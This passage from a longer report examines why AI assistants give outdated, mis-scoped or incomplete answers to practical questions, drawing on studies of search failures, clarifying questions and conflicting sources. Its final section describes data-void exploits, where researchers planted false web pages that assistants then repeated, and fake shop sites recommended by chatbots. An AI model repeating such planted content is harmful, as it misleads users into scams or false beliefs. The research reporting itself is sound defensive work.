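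A wrong assumption about the current year could do the most harm in the search query. Hu and colleagues list a wrong time qualifier in the query as one way a search can fail. A model that wrongly assumes the year is 2024 might search for "registration deadline 2024" and find a page that matches perfectly. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) points out that the closest match to a question can be "a true sentence about another year". Such a page would not contradict the query, so the mistake would be hard to notice from the results.

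### A test of fifteen assistants

The experiments so far mostly tested models under laboratory conditions. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports an early July 2026 test of consumer products. The publication asked 15 assistants, in their default settings, 50 questions in both German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and the other six were controls whose answers had not.

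No assistant invented a change in any of the 195 answers to control questions, where nothing had changed. These answers seem to include some repeated runs. One control question, about Germany's broadcasting fee, was a trap because a proposal to raise the fee from €18.36 to €18.94 had been widely discussed but never enacted. All 15 assistants gave the lower figure. They gave 242 outdated or wrong answers to the questions where something had changed. The published error rate of 16% is calculated from all 1,500 answers in the main test, including 180 to control questions. The rate is 18% for the 1,320 answers about changed facts.

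The answers gave users little warning that information might be outdated, and some attached the current year to an old fact. Mistral's assistant stated that the Deutschlandticket, a monthly pass for local transport across Germany, "costs €49 per month in 2026". The pass cost €49 in 2024, but the price had risen to €63 by 2026. Answering in German, Qwen described the iPhone 16 as Apple's current model "as of July 2026", about ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. It answered the same question correctly in English that day.

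Search Engine World concludes that AI errors consistently reflect outdated information. Its examples support this for facts that have changed, but its total of 242 errors also includes other mistakes. For example, Perplexity gave a German tax allowance of €12,816, which matches neither the 2025 nor the 2026 figure.

The 195 correct control answers are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they cover only six questions. Even if those questions were a random sample of unchanged facts, the assistants could answer all six correctly and still have trouble with more than a third of such facts. The controls show that these assistants didn't invent changes to the six facts, but not that they checked for changes, because an assistant that always repeated what it learned in training would also have passed.

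The number of outdated or wrong answers per 100 ranged from 0 for Claude to 52 for Microsoft's Copilot. Search Engine World attributes the difference to searching, saying that systems that visibly searched on every question stayed current, but it also reports that Copilot visibly ran searches and still came last. Copilot's result fits better with Walters and colleagues' finding that a model can search and still give the old answer.

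A trade publication ran this test for readers who market brands through AI answers, and its author calls the counts "directional, not lab-grade". The questions were chosen because their answers had changed, so the 18% is not an error rate for ordinary use.

A newer source is not always a better guide to the present. Germany taxed restaurant meals at a reduced rate of 7% until the end of 2023, then at 19%, and has taxed them at 7% again since 1 January 2026. Google's AI Mode answered that the reduced rate had expired at the end of 2023, which was true but missed that it was back in force in July 2026. A 2023 page listing the 7% rate would have given the right figure, but a 2025 page would not.

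## What the person asking needs from the answer

An assistant can find an official, up-to-date page and still fail the person who asked. Suppose that on Thursday, 8 October 2026, someone in a Canadian city asks, "Is the library open on Monday?" The assistant finds the library's own page, which lists Monday hours of 10 to 6, and answers yes. Those hours are right for most Mondays, but the library is closed on 12 October because it is Thanksgiving.

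The intent of a practical query is what the person leaves unsaid: which day and place they mean, whose circumstances matter, and what they will do next. The details below are made up, but each could change the right answer to this six-word question.

| What the question leaves out | How it changes the answer |
|---|---|
| Which branch | The central library opens on Mondays, but the branch near the person's home does not |
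| Which Monday | The library closes on 12 October for the holiday and opens as usual on 19 October |
| Term dates | A university library may open late into the evening in term and close at 4 in the break |
| Who is asking | Students can use the reading room until midnight, but the public has to leave at 6 |
| What they will do there | The return slot works on a holiday, but nobody is at the desk to hand over a reserved book |

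Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, give a test for the first two kinds of gap: a question depends on its context if its correct answer differs between two times or two places. By this test, about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, depend on when or where somebody asks them. The share is probably higher for practical queries. Dataset builders often throw out questions that depend on a place because they can't agree on which place to assume, so Zhang and Choi had to make their own by deleting the place from questions that named one.

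They also point out that spotting these questions can take a lot of knowledge. Only someone who knows that Kazakhstan has moved its capital can tell that a question about the capital depends on the date. Similarly, an assistant needs information that a city has several library branches with different hours before it can detect that the person hasn't named one.

### True, current, official and about something else

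A scope mismatch occurs when an assistant answers with a true, current, official statement about a different line, region or group from the one the person needs. A rider might get the first departure in the opposite direction, a voter in Pennsylvania might get Michigan's registration deadline, and a visitor might get the parking fee for residents. The notation used earlier for dates extends to these cases. Let $I$ be a statement's validity interval and $S$ its scope, meaning the lines, places and people it applies to. A person in situation $x$ who needs the answer for time $t$ can rely on the statement only if

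$$t \in I \quad\text{and}\quad x \in S.$$

Checking the publisher and date doesn't establish the second condition. Neither does a groundedness check, which only confirms that the page contains the statement. Scope can also be hard to recover from the page itself. A town's permit page needn't repeat the town's name beside every fee, so an extract may include the fee without the name.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured what happens when a question omits its scope. They first examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. The junior researchers reworded a question after seeing the answer 203 times, and 176 of the new versions added information. Among those 176, the original question most often lacked scope, such as a period, place or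 population (45%). It lacked precise terms in 37% of cases and preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare, in 33%.

Wen and colleagues then took complete questions from three benchmarks and rewrote them with such details removed. Three agents answered both versions, and a judge model scored both answers against the complete question. If $q$ is the complete question, $q_r$ the reduced one, $a(\cdot)$ the agent's answer and $S_d$ the score on one aspect of quality, the effect of the omission is the average of

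$$S_d(a(q_r);\,q) - S_d(a(q);\,q).$$

Removing the scope significantly lowered the score for meeting the person's needs in most combinations of agent and benchmark. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for did not change significantly, falling by 2.9 percentage points for one agent and 0.5 for GPT-5.4. Wen and colleagues describe the risk as "a well-cited answer to a broader or different question".

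Some of the drop was unavoidable, because an agent can't be expected to meet a requirement it never saw. The questions also called for long reports rather than a single time or fee. But without the scope, the agents also searched with more words that weren't in the question, their earlier searches, or the documents they had retrieved. They were apparently filling in a scope from stored knowledge, and in most cases they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

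### Looking something up and getting something done

The standard scheme for sorting search queries by purpose comes from Broder's 2002 paper *A taxonomy of web search*, which divides them into three classes. In a navigational query, the person wants to reach a particular site. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus", for example, probably wants the company's home page. In an informational query, the person wants to read something they assume is already on a page somewhere. In a transactional query, they want to do something online, such as shop, download a file or look something up in a database.

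Broder estimated the shares for AltaVista, an early search engine, in two ways. A pop-up survey with 3,190 valid responses suggested that about 25% of queries were navational, 36% transactional and 39% informational. Reading 400 queries from the log gave 20%, 30% and 48%, though Broder called inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess". These proportions are now of historical interest.

The scheme is still helpful because a practical query's wording can suggest one class while its purpose belongs to another. "How do I register to vote in Michigan?" reads like a request for information, but the person probably wants to register. A page of search results can serve both purposes, with one link to an explanation and another to the registration form. An assistant that writes a single answer has to choose one purpose or address both. When the answer comes only from a form, as with Winnipeg's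 trip planner, the most useful reply may be a link to it.

What the person will do next can also determine which facts belong in the answer. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) gives the example of a passenger who asks a train station clerk when the next train to Montreal leaves. The clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7". The passenger didn't ask for the gate but needs it to board. In another example, somebody asks where the nearest service station is, and it is closed. Answering only "Two blocks east" would be true but misleading, because the person presumably wants to use the station.

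Perrault and colleagues proposed that a helpful listener infers the speaker's plan, looks for obstacles in it and mentions them. This is easier for the clerk, because nearly everyone at the desk wants either to board a train or to meet one. A general assistant faces far more possible plans, but most people who ask whether a library is open intend to go there, so a holiday closure matters whatever they want to do inside. Similarly, if an assistant gives the student in Winnipeg an arrival time along with the departure, the student can tell whether they will make the half past seven shift, even if the assistant doesn't know about it.

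### Accurate answers that leave a voter short

An answer is accurate if everything it states is true, and adequate if it gives the person what they need to act and doesn't mislead them. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, studied ChatGPT and Google's AI and found a wide gap between accuracy and adequacy.

In the first round, in September and October 2025, the researchers asked Google and ChatGPT how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were in six states. Verifiable factual errors appeared in 6.9% of Google's 216 answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281. The second round, in January and February 2026, covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania but added questions about polling places, voting by mail, candidates and vote counting. States United checked the 402 answers against official state sites and found no factual errors.

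That is a real improvement, though the two rounds covered different states and questions, so the drop isn't an exact measure of progress. The published percentages fit a total of about 160 ChatGPT answers in the second round. A true error rate of up to about 2% could still produce no errors in a sample that size. Many of Google's answers in that round were only links, so they contained no claims that could be wrong.

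The researchers also recorded how often an answer mentioned the state's official election website. The Google figures below are for written summaries in a private browser window.

| | Nearest polling place | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.2% | 33.6% | 39.4% |
| Google summaries | 100% | 50% | 55.6% |

States United attributes the high figures for polling places to the question itself. The answer depends on the voter's address, which the assistant doesn't have, so it has little choice but to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. For the other questions, it can give an answer that looks complete, and it usually stops there. This explanation is plausible, although ChatGPT's 88.2% seems to come from only 17 answers.

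States United calls these referrals the most important measure of an answer's usefulness to voters, which is too strong for some of its questions. The date of the general election is the same in every state, and a voter who gets the right date may need nothing more. Another question was which states were swing states, and a state election office is not the place to ask that. The measure makes much better sense for registration, because voters often have to register through the official site. An assistant that explains registration accurately but gives no link has treated a transactional query as an informational one.

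Questions about candidates produced the most incomplete answers. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governor, 35.7% of those about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state. Google's summaries left them out in 44.4%, 42.9% and 42.9%, respectively. Arizona accounted for much of the incompleteness. At least nine people had declared for governor there, and more were still filing. Every written answer about that race was incomplete, compared with 77.8% in Michigan and 44.4% in Pennsylvania. Under almost every test condition, none of the candidate answers linked directly to a state election site.

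States United did not count these omissions as errors because the people named were real candidates. But someone who asks who is running will normally take the reply as a full list. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, explained that when the assistant names a Republican and a Democrat, the voter wrongly concludes that nobody else is running. If the researchers had counted incomplete lists as wrong answers, the error rate in the second round would have been well above zero.

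Partway through the second round, around 2 February 2026, Google began answering many election queries with only a list of links under a nine-word sentence. The earlier summaries had averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 sources, while the lists averaged 9.6 sources. Mentions of the state election site fell from 55.6% to zero by the study's count. That probably overstates the loss, because the lists in the private window still averaged 1.6 links to state government sites. But with no summary to help, voters had to work out which of the ten or so links to trust.

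The change also spoiled a test of whether browsing history affected the answers. The researchers had set up a Google account with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. All 79 responses from that account came after the change and contained only links, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the account from that of the format.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and it mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. In its study, States United treats the last reason as an admission about the company's motives. The chatbot's answer is weak evidence of those motives, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a company decision without having any information about it. The authoritative source for Google's reasons would be a statement from the company, which a chatbot's answer is not.

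The study covers three states and a few weeks, and both products have probably changed since. It also tested ChatGPT's free version without a login, so the results may not apply to paid versions or to accounts with saved memories.

### Answering, asking back or referring

An assistant that lacks a detail can guess it, ask for it, or refer the person to someone who can help. Models have tended to guess. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. GPT-4.1 flagged 76% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but sought clarification 0.3% of the time when asked to answer the same questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest clarification rate, 4.9%, which fell to 2.4% when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

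These models are old, and the request for a direct answer probably discouraged them from asking. The judgements were also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4.1 flagged 52% of the clear questions as ambiguous too. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever it made that judgement would interrupt about half of the people who had asked a clear question. The effect of the passages matters more for assistants that search the web, because a page that answers only one possible meaning of a question may make the question look settled.

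A better rule takes into account what the reply could change. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a clarifying question as the improvement it can be expected to bring. In simplified form,

$$V = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)],$$

where $o$ is the person's reply, $y$ is the answer the assistant then gives, and $U(y)$ is how well that answer serves the person. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. The question is worth asking if $V$ is greater than the trouble it causes. If every branch of the library is closed on Monday, $V$ is zero, because no reply about the branch would change the answer.

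Suppose instead that the central library is open, the only other branch is closed, and the assistant is 80% sure that the person means the central one. A wasted trip takes 40 minutes and a clarifying question takes half a minute. Answering "yes" wastes an average of $0.2 \times 40 = 8$ minutes, so asking is far better. Asking remains better until the assistant is almost 99% sure.

That calculation overstates the benefit of asking because it compares asking with a bare "yes", which is a poor answer. "The central library is open on Monday, but the Riverside branch is closed" answers everyone without a question. If there are twenty branches, the assistant can at least name the one it has assumed. If nine in ten people who meant another branch notice this and ask again, the average time lost by guessing falls from 8 minutes to just under one. Asking would still lose slightly less time than guessing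 if the assistant were 80% confident in its guess, but not if it were 90% confident.

Wen and colleagues found that, in three of their four conditions, answers in which an agent stated an assumption lost more quality than answers in which it noticed no gap. This doesn't necessarily count against stating assumptions. They suggest that the agents may have noticed the gap mainly when it was serious. Their scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can catch it if it's wrong. A reader can do this quickly in a one-line answer about a library, but much more slowly in a long report.

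Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model on simulated conversations, rewarding it for recovering details that the user's request had left out. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. Describing a picture is quite different from asking about a deadline, but the result suggests that assistants may be able to understand people better while asking them fewer questions.

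In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says its models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Britain's Government Digital Service added such questions to GOV.UK Chat, its assistant for government guidance, because some people in an early pilot worded questions in a way the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and got no answer. According to the agency's post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the assistant now asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and answers 88% of the questions within its remit. The post doesn't give the earlier rate, so the effect of the clarifying questions is unclear. They also have a drawback, since an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average and users in tests were happier with faster ones.

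Referring people to an official source is the safest choice for the assistant, so it is easy to overuse. People often turn to an assistant because they couldn't find something on the official site, or didn't want to spend time looking. If every answer sends them back there, the assistant hasn't helped them, and they will probably learn to skip the referral even when it matters. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem when they used a language model to write the 22,066 questions and reference answers about British government services in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They had to adjust the model's instructions so that the answers would not defer to other authorities unnecessarily.

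The complaint is a good argument against giving people a referral instead of an answer, but a weaker one against adding a link to the answer. People in the GOV.UK pilots liked being able to check an answer at its source. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when the guidance covers only part of a question, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer and links to the most relevant page. The team also scores completeness separately from factual accuracy, so an answer like ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor could not get full marks just for getting the names right.

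Some questions should be answered with a referral. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal records. The chatbot can't see those records, and the team is working on a way to hand people over to an adviser who can. Similarly, a voter looking for a polling place needs a link to the lookup tool itself, because the state election site's home page would leave them with another search to do.

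## Whether the error lies in finding the page or in choosing among pages

If an assistant tells the student in Winnipeg in October that the first 676 leaves at 6:42, the old spring time, it may have gone wrong at any of four points:

- It did not search, and answered from stored knowledge.
- It searched for the wrong thing, such as "676 schedule April 2026".
- It searched sensibly, but the results did not include the fall timetable.
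- It found the fall timetable and followed the spring one anyway.

The student sees the same wrong time in each case, but the faults need different fixes. A better search engine would fix the third fault but not the first. Researchers disagree about which fault is most common, partly because they count failures differently.

### Deciding not to search

In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Wired called such answers expected behaviour, because the model's training data ended in September 2024. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputes that explanation. It asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered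 correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the Tow Center attributes the earlier error to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

Searching takes time and money, so most assistants use an automatic system to decide which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. Perplexity's answer then suggested that the user had come across misinformation.

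The Tow Center's argument rests on one prompt asked twice, and the two days of news coverage in between may have made a search more likely. The test shows that the training date alone can't explain the error, but not how often assistants skip a search they need. The companies don't disclose what triggers a search. A question about a captured president at least looks like news, whereas one about a permit fee may look like something a model can answer from its training data.

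Assistants can be less accurate when they skip the search. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 144 questions whose answers change quickly, and it was right 48.6% of the time from stored knowledge and 70.1% of the time with OpenAI's web search.

### Rerunning the model with the right page

The 70.1% was the best result of the 13 models in that test, and Hu and colleagues wanted to know what had gone wrong in the rest. They built a set of tools called TREK, which examines each failure in three steps:

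1. It checks whether the search results included the correct pages, or others with the same information. If they didn't, a judge model decides whether the queries were reasonable. The fault lies with the search if they were, and with the queries if they weren't.
2. It runs the model again with only the correct pages. If the answer is still wrong, the model has trouble interpreting the evidence.
3. If the answer is now right, it runs the model once more with the original search results restored, adding the correct pages if they were missing. If the answer is wrong again, the other pages have distracted the model.

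The last two steps take place even when the search failed, so a single failure can involve faults in both the search and the use of the evidence. Two reviewers checked 94 failures by hand and agreed with nearly all of TREK's diagnoses.

| Share of reviewed failures with a fault in | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The queries or the search | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| The use of the evidence | 88.9% | 100% |

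Most of the faults in using evidence occurred when conflicting pages distracted the models. The published percentages and significance tests are consistent only with samples of 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The implied difference for GPT-5.4 is large despite the small sample, with 13 failures involving only the use of evidence, two involving only the search, and three involving both. A perfect search would therefore have fixed two of the 18.

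GPT-5.4 got 43 questions wrong according to the answer key, but the analysis leaves out about 25 of these failures. Most were probably left out because Hu and colleagues excluded failures in which the key or the grading was at fault. If all of them were excluded for that reason, GPT-5.4 answered about 85% of the soundly graded questions correctly, which is higher than its headline score.

The diagnosis also depends on having a good search engine. When Hu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's search with two outside tools, Tavily and DuckDuckGo, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 41.0% and 36.1%, both lower than its accuracy without search. The published fault rates don't cover those set-ups, where finding the right page could easily have been the larger problem.

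### Adding misleading pages one kind at a time

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also assembled fixed sets of pages for the same 144 questions. Each set contained the correct pages and up to about 20 others. One question was who has won the most Album of the Year awards. An outdated page listed Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins, and an off-target page named Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. The researchers also fabricated a page that gave John Hanes six wins.

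The fabricated pages were copies of a correct page with the answer changed. The researchers also planted old pages with new dates. Both kinds had made-up addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". The models could not search and had to answer from the pages supplied.

| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
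| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With planted unreliable pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same pages, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

The sets with misleading pages were roughly the same length, so the drop comes mainly from the kind of page rather than the amount of text. In a separate check on 64 questions, raising the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 made no significant difference. An assistant that handles outdated pages well may therefore still do badly when a page answers a slightly different question, such as when the first bus runs in the opposite direction.

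The last row probably exaggerates the models' weakness. Up to five fabricated pages could support the same wrong answer, so repetition bias may have contributed. Each could also differ from a correct page in little more than the answer, and with the addresses hidden, even a careful reader might be unable to tell them apart. Two people who checked 30 of the questions still identified the right answer every time, but Hu and colleagues concede that some of the other questions may be unanswerable. They also left out the larger GPT-5.4 because of the cost, so the table doesn't show how the strongest models would do.

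### Relying on labels without checking them

Wan and colleagues' early experiments suggested that models mostly ignore signs of a source's reliability. Hu and colleagues found otherwise when they changed the labels on pages but not the text. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping addresses, so that the correct pages had the suspicious ones, lowered it by 23.6 points. Hiding the addresses had lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by about 9 points, so a misleading address did more harm than no address.

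The two findings are compatible, because Wan and colleagues showed the models no addresses or dates. Signs of care within a text seem to have little effect on models, while a label attached to the text seems to have a large effect.

Assistants don't use the labels especially well, though. The planted pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 55.6% to 43.1% even though the suspicious addresses were visible. When Hu and colleagues had it filter the pages first and answer from what remained, its accuracy rose to 57.6%. It could evidently recognise many of the bad pages, but made much less use of that ability when it answered directly. Yao and colleagues saw a similar gain when they had models score web addresses in a separate step.

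Some of the 14.5-point gain may come from the filtering prompt's mention of trust rather than from the extra step. That prompt instructed the model to remove untrustworthy information, while the prompt for a direct answer instructed it to find the latest value using the documents' dates and didn't mention reliability. Against outdated and off-target pages alone, filtering did not help (52.8%, compared with 55.6% without it). The instruction about dates also means that a model misled by swapped dates was partly following its instructions.

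The models in this test could not look up who ran a site, so they could only compare the pages with each other. An assistant with web access can check more, but often doesn't. The model that named PayPal's former CEO, for example, did not open any search results. For a bus time, checking a label would mean finding out whether the web address belongs to the transit agency, and whether the date on the page is when the timetable took effect or when somebody last edited the page.

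### Why other studies found more search failures

In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) diagnosed 3,131 failed answers to questions that require combining several facts. In 52% of them, a reasonable query had not returned enough evidence, and in another 22% the query itself was misdirected. In only 13%, the model had enough evidence but reasoned badly. The remaining 12% were right in substance but in the wrong format.

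These proportions are nearly the reverse of TREK's, but Jiao and colleagues assigned each failure to its earliest fault. If a model missed the right page and would also have misread it, they counted only the search failure. Their method therefore can't show how many answers a better search would have corrected. They also used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and had them search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The copy contains one version of each article, so the models rarely had to choose between an old page and its replacement.

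In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents contained enough to answer each question. Five of the models found none of those documents in 51.6% to 64.1% of their failures. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, found at least one in 52% of its failures.

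Those failures include runs in which the model never gave an answer. Counting only the wrong answers a user would have seen lowers the share due to search from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6, and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. The questions also come from a benchmark designed to require long searches for scattered evidence. Practical queries usually don't require this. A search for a bus time, for example, returns plenty of pages that list one. In that respect, practical queries are more like the questions in TREK, though some answers, such as those Navigo generates on request, are not on any page a search can find.

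Longer searches seem to help less than one might expect. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that models that located the evidence usually did so early, while those that failed kept searching without finding the missing evidence. They estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each model's correct answers. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes the same pattern in seven research agents, which increasingly returned to pages they had already seen.

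Whether an error lies in finding the page or in choosing among pages also depends on when a page counts as found. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces five failures by hand. In one, the correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. The search results listed three of the four correct pages, but the agent opened a page about the largest mosques instead and answered "Faisal Mosque". Both Hu and colleagues and Liu, Zhu and colleagues count a page as found once it appears in the results, so by their standard the search succeeded and the agent chose badly. If a page counted as found only once the agent had read it, the same error would be a failure to find the correct pages.

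Some evidence also suggests that reasoning models aren't easily distracted. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models two documents with the evidence and 16 without it. When allowed to reason before answering, Qwen3-8B did about as well with all 18 as with only the two. But neither of their main question sets was designed to test whether models can tell current versions of a fact from outdated ones. Extra documents may do little harm to a reasoning model unless they contain a believable rival answer, as an old timetable does.

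For a practical query, a capable model with a good search engine seems more likely to choose the wrong page from the results than to fail to find the right one. With a weak search tool, the opposite may well be true.

### Questions on which search results mislead

The hardest questions in TREK come from the benchmark *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Six researchers spent eight months writing 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They kept 111 as a core set because five models, including GPT-4.1, had failed each one in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 later answered 43.2% of the core set and 63.8% of the full set. Because the researchers selected questions that earlier models had failed, these scores don't indicate how often an assistant is wrong in ordinary use.

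Pham and colleagues also gave some models only the correct page. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the full set rose from 20.5% with search to 48.0%. Finding and choosing the right page would have more than doubled its score, but it would still have got over half the questions wrong. Many of the questions involve counting, calculation or reading a chart. Five researchers who had not written the questions averaged 38.8% on 50 of them with Google, and 50.4% when given five pages, one of which had the answer. Most practical queries need much less interpretation, so choosing the page probably accounts for more of their difficulty.

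Search can also make a model less accurate. Adding Google results to the prompt cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%. Accuracy fell most on facts that never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, and rose slightly on fast-changing facts, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Making an assistant search every time would fix the fault that the Tow Center described, but it could replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

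Newer models do better. OpenAI's o3 answered 17.2% of the fast-changing questions correctly in 2025. On what appear to be the same 64 questions, Hu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 54.7% for GPT-5.4 and 56.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the questions and answers are now online, and a model could have learned them or looked them up.

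The newer results also cast doubt on SealQA's finding that more reasoning brings no reliable gain. GPT-5.4 scored 26.6% on these questions at its ordinary setting and 54.7% at high reasoning effort. Across all 144 questions in TREK, the model also took in about four times as much text at the high setting, so the gain could come from more searching, better judgement or both.

### What each kind of disagreement calls for

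An assistant that has found several pages with different answers still has to work out why they differ. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts such cases into five types and proposes a response to each. Annotators applied the scheme to Google results for 458 queries. The practical examples in the table are made up.

| Type | Queries | Suitable response | Practical example |
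|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | One page has the pool opening at "9" and another at "9 a.m." |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers | Two branches of a library have different hours |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the debate neutrally | Reviewers disagree about which campsite is nicer |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the current answer, perhaps mentioning the old one | Two pages list last year's and this year's permit fees |
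| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source | A blog has the wrong deadline |

The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is on the web. The types can also be hard to tell apart. Their example of misinformation is a page that dates the release of a season of *Prison Break* to 30 May 2017. According to another page, the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the first page may have mistaken the end date for the release date.

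The type matters because different types need different responses. A neutral summary suits a dispute about whether fasting helps people with diabetes. But if a bus timetable has been replaced and an assistant reports that "some sources list the bus at 6:42 and others at 6:57", it has treated an outdated time as a difference of opinion. Cattan and colleagues saw this mistake in an answer about how many people have visited the International Space Station. The answer set an outdated figure of 258 beside another source's "over 260", as if the two sources disagreed. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the lower numbers as older.

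The best of five models identified the type 65.3% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers suited the type in 59% to 68% of cases, and telling them the correct type raised this by about 24 percentage points on average. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

However, most of that gain came from matters of opinion. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, knowing the type raised the share of suitable answers from 36.2% to 87.9% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74.2% to 80.3% on outdated information and misinformation combined. The second increase is about four queries. An assistant that knows one of two timetables is outdated still has to work out which one.

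The scheme also depends on the assistant finding both sides of a disagreement. If it retrieves only the spring timetable, the case looks like "no conflict", and the recommended response is a direct answer with no mention of uncertainty.

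## Unofficial pages written to be believed

An expired timetable misleads people by accident, usually because nobody took it down or gave it an end date. Someone can exploit the same weaknesses on purpose. Assistants tend to repeat a plausible page when nothing contradicts it, so a false page has a good chance of becoming the answer if no other page addresses the question.

### Questions that few pages answer

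A data void is a question or search term for which little or no reliable material exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. If a fraudster invented the name, every page about Ulvexa may come from the fraudster. On an ordinary results page, the parent might notice that only obscure sites mention it. An assistant turns those sites into a fluent answer with a few links, which makes the lack of evidence harder to see.

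Many local and commercial details are close to being data voids. Perhaps only one or two genuine pages give a garage's phone number or a village campsite's fee, because nobody else has a reason to publish them. Suppose that $g$ genuine pages and $f$ false ones answer a question, and that an assistant reads $k$ of them at random. The chance that it reads only false ones is

$$\binom{f}{k}\Big/\binom{g+f}{k}.$$

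If an assistant reads two pages at random and three false pages exist, the chance that both are false is 50% when there is one genuine page and about 0.3% when there are forty. Search engines don't choose at random, and a good one should rank the garage's own page first, so the 50% is not a forecast. But three false pages clearly matter far more when few other pages answer the question.

Guerra and colleagues tested this by publishing 56 harmless false pages, one for each data void. One page claimed that small aircraft are always red, and linked this to an airshow in Singapore. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The false content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers. Of the answers that repeated the content, 26.8% included a warning, so about 22% of all answers repeated it without one. A sceptical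 tone helped slightly at most.

The published percentages also imply that every success came from the 41 pages that search engines could most easily find. The other 15 never appeared in an answer, so a search engine that keeps a false page out of its results also protects the assistant from it.

The questions contained the planted terms or claims, so these rates apply to people who already have the false idea in mind. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children would be much less likely to reach the Ulvexa page. One false page about a heavily covered news story had a success rate of 11.1%. This is consistent with other coverage offering some protection, but one page isn't enough to establish that.

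### Fake shops and phone numbers

Fraudsters already exploit shopping questions put to AI assistants. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants about some 151 brands, including where to buy them and what their regional websites were. Sites that impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

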